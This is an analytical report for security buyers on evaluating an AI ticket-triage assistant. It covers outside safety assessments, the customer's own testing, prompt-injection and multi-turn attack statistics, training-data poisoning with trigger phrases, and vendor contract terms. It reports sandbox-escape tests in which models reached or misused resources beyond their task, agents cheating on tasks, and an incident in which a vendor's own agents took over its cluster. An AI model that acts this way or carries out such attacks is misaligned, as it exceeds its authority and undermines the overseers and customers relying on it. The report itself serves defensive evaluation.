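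Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety staff, so he may have a grievance, but he knows better than most people what outsiders could see. Mother Jones also has a competing interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

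Critics can cite Transluce instead of Korbak, since Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure close to that of an employee studying the same questions.

OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their needs, includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, according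 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is much more than a tester gets through a public interface, so the pilots improve on earlier practice, but they don't fulfill Altman's promise.

The dispute sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the entire scope of the assessment as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. Chen said that assessors have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and to staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI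 refused, so it is hard to say who is right.

If Meinke's description is accurate, the restriction is serious. One of the four claims Apollo is supposed to check is that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use, and nobody can establish that by examining only part of one model's training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the narrower scope could leave Apollo unable to say whether models can act against users. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report would still help customers, provided OpenAI didn't later cite the pilot as proof of safety.

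### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum had already proposed terms for this kind of work in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including Brundage and several of Transluce's leaders, who signed in a personal capacity.

| The Forum's condition | How OpenAI's pilots compare |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and have no significant commercial business with the developer | Transluce is unpaid and controls its report; Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's |
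| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Four do, but none reviews whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments |
| Evaluators publish their methods, terms and findings, with redactions only for critical interests | Apollo and Transluce can describe their limits, but OpenAI can seek wider redactions, and Transluce can't report on internal-only models |
| Evaluators are safe from lawsuits or loss of funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions | Transluce describes a way to take complaints up to a board committee, but no such protection |
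| Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees | They don't, by Transluce's own account |

The letter states what evaluators want, and evaluators have an interest in asking for more. The access condition is demanding for a company worried about theft of its models. The condition on publication seems the hardest to give up, because if the vendor can remove the evidence, a customer can only take the assessor's conclusion on trust.

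Four days after the letter, OpenAI set out its own view, naming four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly give software companies the same opportunity, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But customers should be able to see the original finding as well as the repair, because a report marked only "resolved" doesn't show how bad the problem was or whether the vendor would have found it alone.

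Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators before OpenAI did, and Altman made his promise in response. Anthropic pledged employee-level access, which is stronger on the Forum's last condition than what OpenAI has delivered. But a pledge isn't yet evidence about any model, and access alone doesn't determine who pays the evaluators or what they may publish. A CISO buying from Anthropic should ask for the details Transluce gave about its work at OpenAI, including the length of the assessment, the models it covers and the developer's power to redact.

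### Who checks the assessors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several large AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to judge whether those controls work. An independent board committee is supposed to oversee the findings and the response. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord.

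Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and claim to have kept the same promise as a competitor that let in its harshest critics. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so rules favouring accredited assessors would probably bring it business. Her objection is still sound, as OpenAI's programme illustrates. OpenAI calls both Transluce's review and Goodfire's debugging embedded assessments, though only Transluce's was designed to tell outsiders whether OpenAI's tests are any good.

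Accreditation wouldn't solve everything. Desai accepts that technical evaluators understand how models behave and audit firms understand controls and governance, but that neither background is enough to assess a whole AI system. She points to a new joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, an AI insurance company, that pairs a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A quarter is slightly shorter than the estimated gap between major model releases, so the tests should at least keep up with most of them.

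Brundage and colleagues want a separate body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, to supervise AI auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Until such a body exists, customers have to do some of the checking themselves. They can ask the vendor who paid for an assessment, who chose its scope, what it left out and whether the assessor could have published a bad result.

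State law may eventually require part of this work. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, but that is too late for a CISO who has to decide about the ticket assistant now. A register of auditors, such as California's, could make auditors easier to find, but being listed wouldn't show that an auditor was competent or that the developer had given the auditor enough access.

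## What can the customer's own tests show?

Neither the vendor nor any outside assessor has tried the ticket assistant on this company's tickets. The company can do that itself before anyone relies on the assistant's results. Its tests can provide evidence on two of the five claims: that the model does its task and nothing more, and that it withstands hostile input. They can't show whether the vendor deletes tickets on time or has an intruder in its network.

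The company has to test the exact configuration it will run, because small differences can greatly change the results. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations of several messages. The attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with the model's reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. A company that tested with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money could be running a model much more vulnerable to attack than the one it approved. Results for one model also may not hold for others in the same family. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, reports that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary agent tasks and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

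### Old tickets with known answers

Last year's tickets make good test material because the company now knows how they turned out. The right answer for each ticket is what the investigation eventually found, which may differ from the priority an analyst first gave it. Engineers can use some of these tickets while writing the assistant's instructions. They should hold out the rest for the final test, because instructions adjusted to fit particular tickets will probably work better on those tickets than on new ones.

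A random sample would contain too few intrusions. If three tickets in a thousand record a real intrusion, an assistant that marked every ticket "low" would score 99.7%. The company should collect as many past intrusions as it can, say 100, and score the assistant on them separately from a few hundred ordinary tickets.

Testing a hosted model sends these tickets to the vendor, and records of past intrusions are some of the most sensitive a company has. So the terms on data storage and training need to be in force before the test starts.

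The assistant's score means little until the company compares it with the analysts' score on the same tickets. Suppose the analysts originally misjudged seven of the 100 intrusions and the assistant misjudges five, including two that the analysts also got wrong. They then disagree on eight tickets, with the assistant right on five and the analysts right on three. Eight tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 73% of the time, so the test gives no real reason to prefer either. Even if the scores were equal, the assistant could be riskier, because an attacker who finds wording that fools it can use that wording on every ticket.

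The company should also test the analysts and the assistant together, since that is how they will work. The company can put 20 deliberately wrong summaries into a practice queue and count how many the analysts catch. If they miss half, the human check is much weaker than the company assumes in approving the assistant.

The business owner and the CISO should agree on pass marks before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a team that wants the tool will find reasons to accept a disappointing score. Repeated attempts can also make a pass meaningless. A configuration that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If engineers try ten versions of the instructions, each with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A version chosen that way should be retested on new tickets.

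Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what a test measured and what claims that supports, as scientists do for any experiment. A test on old tickets can support the claim that the assistant ranked 95 of 100 past intrusions as urgent, but not the claim that the assistant is safe.

### Wrong answers, needless refusals and overreach

A single overall score would combine failures that have very different consequences. The same ticket can produce any of them, so the company should write down in advance what each failure would look like and set a separate pass mark for each.

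| Test ticket | Good result | Wrong answer | Needless refusal | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary alert about a failed backup | An accurate summary and a sensible priority | It reports that the backup succeeded | It declines because the alert mentions malware | It restarts the backup server |
| A phishing email with hidden instructions | It describes the email as phishing | It ranks the email as a newsletter | It drops the ticket, so no analyst sees it | It locks an account that the email names |
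| A request to attach a login record it can't open | It says so and passes the ticket to an analyst | It invents the contents of the record | It won't summarise the rest of the ticket either | It uses another account to open the record |
| A ticket that contains an administrator's password | It warns an analyst that the password is exposed | It attributes the password to the wrong system | It won't process the ticket at all | It logs in with the password |

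An assistant that can only return text can't overreach in any of these ways, so the last column matters only for an agent.

Needless refusals are worth counting separately, because an assistant can block every attack and still be useless. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a filter that discards any document it considers suspicious. Under one attack, the agent using this filter completed only 16.19% of its users' real tasks. Such a filter would not work for the ticket assistant, because employees send it the emails they find suspicious.

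Testers should look at what changed in the systems an agent could reach, because the agent's own account may be wrong. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, checks whether the agent took a forbidden action and whether the database ended up in a safe state. If the outcome was safe, a second model judges whether the agent explicitly refused the improper request. In a sample of 100 safe outcomes, the judge found 58 explicit refusals. The other 42 did not count because *TACT-Bench* excludes cases where the agent was merely confused or failed to carry out the action. The researchers chose the sample to cover different models and settings, so 42% is not an estimate of how often this happens. But a company should count such cases separately from refusals, because an agent that was safe only through incompetence may become dangerous when the vendor improves it.

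The last two rows of the table cover an impossible task and a tempting option outside the assistant's scope. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's large-scale version of these tests. It sets routine tasks in a weakened sandbox, of the kind Anthropic also used for Mythos 5.2, with something useful outside. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, Anthropic ran six Claude models through more than 1,700 scenarios without the commercial products' safeguards, and some of the tasks were impossible to finish from inside. The four newest models looked outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic counted as misuse only what any reasonable reading of the task would forbid.

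Anthropic's changes to the set-up are the most useful part for customers. When it added a description of the sandbox and six rules, including one telling the model to stop and report when a task needed access it didn't have, the models went outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less, but Mythos 5 still went outside in almost a quarter of scenarios. In a separate trial, a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. A company could give its ticket agent similar rules and a way to report a missing permission, then run the same tests with and without them. Anthropic used its own models and scenarios, so a customer may not get the same reduction.

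The customer should run all of these tests in a copy of the ticket system with invented accounts and no route to live ones. Someone should try to get out of the copy before the agent is put in it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both wrong about what their agents could reach. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since paused many of its evaluations that give models internet access.

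### How often prompt injection works

Published attack success rates can help a company decide which models are worth testing, but they mean little without the test conditions. These include whether the attacker gets one attempt or a hundred, whether the attacker can revise a failed attack, and whether the target is the bare model or a finished product with its filters on.

The table below includes results that Anthropic published in 2025 on its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, and on Claude Opus 4.5. It also includes a CAISI test from January 2025. The Gray Swan results come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The last row is from the university study that Help Net Security describes, in which researchers retrained small models to resist injection.

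| Test | Attempts | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, January 2025 | One per task | Existing attacks, then new ones that testers devised for this model | 11% for the best existing attack, 81% for the best new one |
| Anthropic: Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 test cases | Fixed cases, with new safeguards off and then on | 23.6% off, 11.2% on |
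| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | One, 10 and 100 | A Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, on the model without product filters | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% |
| Gray Swan: several models, late 2026 | Up to 15 | Attacks that Gray Swan collected through public contests | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
| University researchers: retrained small models, 2026 | One, then about 250 | Ready-made attacks, then attackers that kept rewriting, on 40 especially vulnerable tasks | Under 0.5% on average, then up to 10% of the tasks |

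The best models of late 2026 appear much harder to hijack than those of 2025, although the benchmarks differ too much to say by how much. Current models also differ enormously from one another. Nemotron is an open-weight model from Nvidia, and iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. A company that chose Nemotron to keep its tickets on its own machines would protect the data from the vendor but make the assistant easier for a phisher to manipulate. It could add its own filters, but it would have to test those too.

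Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 benchmarks it developed with Nvidia. Nvidia's own model, Nemotron, evidently didn't score well despite that collaboration.

A buyer should ask a vendor how many attempts its headline figure covers before comparing it with another model's. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that this model resisted 97.13% of the attacks hidden in outside material, which means 2.87% worked. Gemini 4 Argon's figure is 2.3%, but that allows the attacker up to 15 attacks. If OpenAI's figure is for a single attempt, and each further attempt had the same chance, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 35% of the time.

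### The arithmetic of a clean run

If a model passes all n independent tests, its highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n. For example, if hostile emails worked 1% of the time, the chance that none of 300 would work is 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 clean trials, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the upper bound p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is very close to 3/n when n is large.

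| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. In the formula, n counts only the relevant cases. If the assistant ranks 600 old tickets correctly but only 100 of them record intrusions, it could still miss up to 3% of intrusions.

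Customers can therefore rule out common failures with a small test, but ruling out rare ones takes a very large one. At 400 tickets a day, 30,000 tickets is the whole queue for 75 days, and somebody has to establish the right answer to each ticket, which few companies will do. If a failure would be unacceptable even once in 10,000 times, it usually makes more sense to remove the permission that makes it possible.

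Attackers benefit from repeated attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An assistant that passed the 300-email test could still be this vulnerable.

For Opus 4.5, the formula was reasonably accurate for 10 attempts but far too pessimistic for 100. Based on a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, it predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. Some tasks were probably much harder to hijack than others, so extra attempts mostly repeated failures on the hard ones.

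### When the assumptions fail

Real attackers can also do much better than the formula predicts. They revise what fails, so their fifth attempt may have a far better chance than their first. In the university study, attackers that kept rewriting their attacks succeeded on up to 10% of the tasks, whereas ready-made attacks almost never worked. Part of that gap comes from the choice of tasks, since the researchers picked 40 that simple attacks had already broken on an unprotected model. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% is clearer evidence, because the model stayed the same while the attacks changed.

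Skill at attacking models also varies a great deal. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of those messages broke a model. Only 1,179 of the contestants succeeded. The contest covered more than prompt injection, so the 2.8% isn't an injection rate, but the results show why a test by an employee with no experience of such attacks may reveal little about what an expert could do.

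Test emails may also be less varied than they look. Help Net Security reports that one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, while another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried new attacks on both. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other in 11. The researchers think both tools had mostly reworded a few techniques, so the larger collection contained more rewordings but not many more techniques. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups.

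The 3/n rule requires independent trials. If 3,000 hostile emails consist of 30 techniques, each reworded 100 times, and the wording makes no difference, the company has effectively run 30 trials. If none of the emails succeeds, the company can rule out only a failure rate above about 10%, not 0.1%. A vendor that says it tested thousands of attacks should be able to say how many distinct techniques those attacks included.

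Ordinary test cases can mislead in a similar way. Last year's tickets don't include next year's software, suppliers or scams. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that developers can't put a model in every possible situation, so they use tests in more limited settings as proxies. In a recent OpenAI study, some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so tests can also make a model look worse than it is. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production. This suggests that a customer's own tests may be more useful for choosing between two models than for predicting how often the chosen one will fail.

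### The weakness of single-prompt tests

Many tests send one message and grade one answer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues that this can miss a lot, because people often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually. A model that "handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth", as Ryan quotes it. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and react to the tested model's answers. Kumari reports that Anthropic fails the whole conversation if any response is inappropriate.

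Outside results support the criticism. Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies and found attack success rates of 2% to 65% for single prompts and 8% to 88% for attacks over several messages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes a study at EPFL, a Swiss university, that used 176 harmful tasks. Agents built on some models completed about twice as many of the tasks when the attacker split each one into harmless-looking steps.

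These studies mostly involve users who want to misuse the model, which is not the main danger for a ticket assistant used by employees. But an outsider can also reply to a ticket several times, and each reply may change how the assistant reads the next one. Petersen describes a real case, which Meta admitted in June, where attackers used simple persuasion to make its AI support assistant give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. The company testing the ticket assistant should therefore test whole email threads as well as single emails, and start each test with the ticket as the last message left it.

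Longer tests are harder to grade, and many companies will want another model to grade them. They don't need one for results they can check directly, such as whether an account is locked. Anthropic advises checking a model grader against human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty in the results. For *TACT-Bench*, two people read the same 100 conversations without seeing the grader's answers and agreed with it 95% of the time on average. A company could do the same with 100 of its own results in a day or two.

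Anthropic wrote its advice for developers, and much of it concerns conversations about subjects such as self-harm. The company also has an interest in how people judge its models. But telling developers to distrust simple safety scores weakens its own marketing, and the criticism is consistent with what Cisco and EPFL found.

### Rare triggers and poisoned training data

Some faults will almost never appear in a customer's tests, however careful the tests are. For example, a model might have a backdoor, a fault that makes it misbehave only on tickets that contain a particular phrase. An attacker may be able to create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means planting documents where a developer is likely to collect them.

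In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents, which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to the phrase, but the attack didn't work reliably with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the attack seemed to need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data.

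The finding makes poisoning look more practical than many people had assumed, because writing 250 web pages is easy. But the attacker would still have to get them into the developer's training data. The backdoor in the study also only produced gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the researchers didn't know whether the finding would hold for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. The study gives no reason to think any particular commercial model has a backdoor.

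A clean test is weak evidence that the model has no trigger phrase. If the phrase occurs naturally in one ticket in a million, a test of 30,000 tickets has only about a 3% chance of including it. The 3/n bound would still be correct for tickets like those in the test. But an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in an email, and the assistant reads emails from anyone.

Developers have much better access than customers and still can't exclude this kind of problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low, but lists as a limitation that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". The report is about catastrophic risks, but a customer looking for a hidden fault in the ticket assistant faces the same difficulty with less information. Downloading an open-weight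 model doesn't solve this, because nobody can read a trigger phrase directly from billions of parameters.

As with prompt injection, the customer can still limit the damage by limiting the assistant's authority.

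## What can a contract secure?

The customer mostly has to rely on the vendor's word that it deletes tickets on time and doesn't train a later model on them. A contract gives the customer a remedy if the vendor breaks its word.

Contracts work best for things the vendor's staff decide. Staff can keep the customer's tickets out of the training data, delete them on schedule and email the customer about a break-in, but they don't decide whether the model will obey instructions hidden in white text in a phishing email. If a vendor promised that it never would, the first successful attack would put the vendor in breach of contract, but the model would still have buried an alert, and the customer could only claim damages.

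A customer can still write a useful clause about hostile input by asking for things the vendor controls. The vendor can promise to serve a named model version, to keep its filters on and to tell the customer before changing them. These promises keep the customer's own test results relevant for longer, though they don't make the model safe.

### The published terms

OpenAI and Anthropic publish standard business terms, which apply unless a customer negotiates different terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 with OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement and its data processing addendum, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2025).

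| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Not allowed |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of the agreement ending, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep the data | Promptly on request, except for backups and data the law requires Anthropic to keep |
| New subcontractors | The customer has 30 days to object | No clause in the main terms, which leave data protection to an addendum |
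| Incident notice | "Without undue delay", for personal data | No clause in the main terms |
| Changes to the service | Notice if an update materially reduces what the service does | No clause on changes to models |
| Audit | The latest audit reports once a year, and limited inspections at the customer's expense | No clause in the main terms |
| Indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
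| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Termination by the vendor | Mainly for a serious breach that the customer doesn't fix within 30 days | At any time, with 30 days' notice |

OpenAI also revised its main agreement from 1 January 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists the same liability cap and 30-day deletion in the revised agreement, but a language model wrote that summary. Customers should check the other terms against the current text before relying on them.

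Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that its model will behave well. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and otherwise supplies them "as is". Anthropic also supplies its services "as is". Its terms make the customer responsible for deciding where a person should review the output, and Anthropic can cite that clause if the analysts stop opening tickets marked "low" and miss an intrusion.

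The clauses on training are the clearest in either contract. Someone at OpenAI could still read a ticket, though, because the company may use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Both vendors may also use feedback that customers volunteer, so an analyst who pastes a ticket into a complaint about its summary might give away more than intended.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

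Under zero data retention (ZDR), the vendor processes a ticket, returns the summary and stores neither, with stated exceptions. Anthropic's customers have to ask for ZDR, and the company decides who gets it. Even with ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may store inputs or outputs to comply with the law or combat misuse.

ZDR also depends on which features the customer's engineers use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of December 2026, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through the Files API until someone deletes them or they expire. Batch processing, which handles many requests together, stores data for 29 days. ZDR doesn't cover the playground where engineers try out prompts. A company with ZDR could therefore leave copies of its tickets at Anthropic by uploading attachments, sending a night's tickets as one batch or testing a prompt in the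 playground. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that ZDR doesn't cover, so someone at the company has to check which features the assistant uses.

Anthropic's strongest models are a larger exception. IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention since 9 June 2026 for a group it calls Covered Models. By December the group included versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

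To use these models, a customer with ZDR can accept 30-day retention in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, or ask Anthropic for an exemption. Eligible customers can also use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which puts the data Anthropic needs for safety checks in the customer's own storage. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't a Covered Model, so a ticket assistant could run on it under ZDR. That is probably the better choice for summarizing tickets, unless the company's tests show that Opus 5.5 isn't good enough.

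### When a court overrides a deletion promise

Both vendors' deletion clauses have an exception for data that the law requires them to keep. Such an exception can be broad. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected consumers and ordinary API customers who had nothing to do with the case.

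OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under that order ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case. By then, OpenAI had kept some conversations for months that it would normally have deleted after 30 days.

The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with ZDR. This is a good reason to prefer ZDR to a promise of quick deletion, because a vendor can't hand over a ticket it never stored. The protection isn't absolute, since Anthropic's ZDR has an exception for legal holds and a court could order a vendor to start storing data. A customer should ask the vendor to notify it of any such order. Anthropic already promises to notify customers promptly when the law compels it to disclose their confidential information, unless the law forbids notice, and to cooperate with their efforts to narrow the disclosure. Because that clause is about disclosure,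 the customer should make sure it also covers orders to keep data.

### When privacy terms limit access

Strict privacy terms can also prevent a security team from using some of the product. Anthropic's models block certain kinds of security work by default because attackers do it too. The company's Cyber Verification Program relaxes these blocks for approved defenders.

For much of 2026, customers had to give up zero data retention (ZDR) to use Anthropic's programme for relaxing cyber blocks. In April, the application form, *Cyber Use Case*, stated that organisations with ZDR were not eligible. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* still required data retention in July. In August, Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, which explained the programme to users of its coding tool, stated that ZDR was off for all requests to the models with relaxed blocks.

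Anthropic has since loosened the rule. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, lets organisations exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos use the programme with zero data retention for their own internal work. Other members must still accept retention, which Anthropic says helps it monitor and mitigate misuse.

The ticket assistant doesn't need the programme, because Anthropic allows customers to triage security alerts with its ordinary models. An agent that tests whether flaws in the company's systems are exploitable might well need it, and its inputs would include details of flaws the company hasn't repaired yet. A CISO would especially not want a vendor to store those details. Anthropic has a reasonable case for monitoring the accounts with the most dangerous capabilities, but the customer bears the risk if someone steals the stored data.

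### Subcontractors, location and incident notice

Under OpenAI's addendum, a customer can object to a new subprocessor within 30 days of receiving notice. If the two sides can't settle the objection within another 30 days, either may end the services that depend on that subprocessor, and the customer gets back any fees prepaid for the remaining period. The customer therefore can't veto the subprocessor. OpenAI may give notice in a blog post, and it emails only customers who have subscribed. Someone on the CISO's staff should subscribe, since the first 30 days could otherwise pass before anyone notices.

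The addendum also allows OpenAI to transfer European personal data to other countries under standard clauses approved by the European Commission. These clauses make a transfer lawful but don't keep the tickets in Europe. A customer that needs the tickets to stay in one region has to get a separate commitment from OpenAI and then use the product settings that implement it.

OpenAI promises to notify customers of a personal data breach, including one at a subprocessor, without undue delay after becoming aware of it. If a subprocessor is slow to tell OpenAI about a breach, as Mixpanel was, customers could remain uninformed without OpenAI breaking its promise.

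The promise also covers only personal data. The theft of a network diagram with nobody's name on it would not trigger the clause. The July 2026 takeover of OpenAI's cluster by its own agents would not trigger it either if, as OpenAI says, the takeover left customer data untouched. A CISO may still want to hear about such an incident before it appears in the news.

A stronger clause would cover all customer content and set a notice deadline in hours. It would also require notice when one of the vendor's own models gains unauthorised access to systems that hold customer content, even if nobody finds evidence that the model read any of it.

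### Model changes and the right to inspect

A new model version can rank tickets differently without losing any feature. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required it to notify customers only when an update materially reduced the functionality of its services. A customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave. Most companies would struggle to rerun their tests and reach a decision in a week. The deadline was stricter when an update weakened OpenAI's security measures, because the five days ran from the date of the update, whether or not the customer had noticed it.

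Anthropic's main terms don't require it to give notice of model changes. Anthropic can also change the terms 30 days after posting the new version, or immediately if a change in the law requires it. A customer that wants stable terms needs a separately signed agreement that Anthropic can't amend alone.

The contract should require a minimum notice period before the vendor changes or withdraws the named version, long enough for the company to repeat its tests. Notice of changes to the vendor's filters is just as useful. Vendors will reasonably resist delaying a filter that blocks a new attack, but they could agree to report urgent changes afterwards.

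Contracts give customers only narrow inspection rights. OpenAI lets customers inspect its handling of personal data at most once a year, at their own expense and only to the extent that data protection law requires. Where the law permits, it may give them a summary of its audit reports instead. These rights don't let a customer examine how OpenAI trained a model or why it relaxed a filter. Only embedded assessors have begun to get the access needed for that.

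Customers may need permission to test their own assistant. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Staff who send hostile emails to the ticket assistant to test its filters are arguably doing that, though OpenAI would have little reason to object. A sentence in the contract allowing customers to test the security of their own configuration would remove the doubt.

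### Who pays when something goes wrong

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal claims and costs. Both vendors will defend a customer against claims that their services infringe intellectual property, including, with exceptions, claims about the model's outputs. A software company that ships AI-written code may value this highly, but it does little for a company with a ticket assistant, because a five-line summary of an alert is unlikely to infringe anyone's copyright.

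The customer also indemnifies the vendor. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers had to defend OpenAI against third-party claims related to any application they had built on its services. Suppose a phishing email causes the ticket assistant to send a supplier's bank details to a criminal, and the supplier sues OpenAI. The company that built the assistant might have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own.

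The liability cap is the largest gap. Suppose the assistant costs $2,000 a month, and after a year a break-in at the vendor exposes the tickets. The company spends $600,000 on investigation, lawyers and letters to the people affected. Under either vendor's cap, it could recover at most $24,000, or 4% of its loss. If the break-in came after two months, the cap would be $4,000. Because the cap is based on fees, it can be far below the damage when an inexpensive assistant reads very sensitive tickets.

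The two contracts differ on which losses a customer can claim within that limit. Both generally exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made an exception if OpenAI breached its security measures or confidentiality. The customer could then claim more kinds of loss, but the total still couldn't exceed 12 months of fees unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully. Anthropic makes no exception for breaches of confidentiality, either to the exclusion of indirect losses or to the limit.

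Vendors have a decent argument for capping their liability. One break-in at a vendor could harm thousands of customers at once, so unlimited liability could bankrupt it, and then nobody would receive much. A customer can insure itself against some of the loss the vendor doesn't cover. It should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers damage by an agent using permissions the customer gave it, because the insurer could argue that nobody broke in.

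Preview and beta features leave customers even less protected. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limited the company's liability for these features to $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was less. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services and stated that they had not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services. A SOC 2 report might therefore not cover beta features, so a CISO should keep sensitive tickets out of them.

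### Responsibility for an agent's actions

Vendors are also writing specific rules for agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override its main agreement where the two conflict, cover "dots and related agentic features" and tell customers: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must also set clear instructions and appropriate limits, provide suitable oversight and take responsibility for any purchases. ConductAtlas dates the new responsibilities to 30 September 2026.

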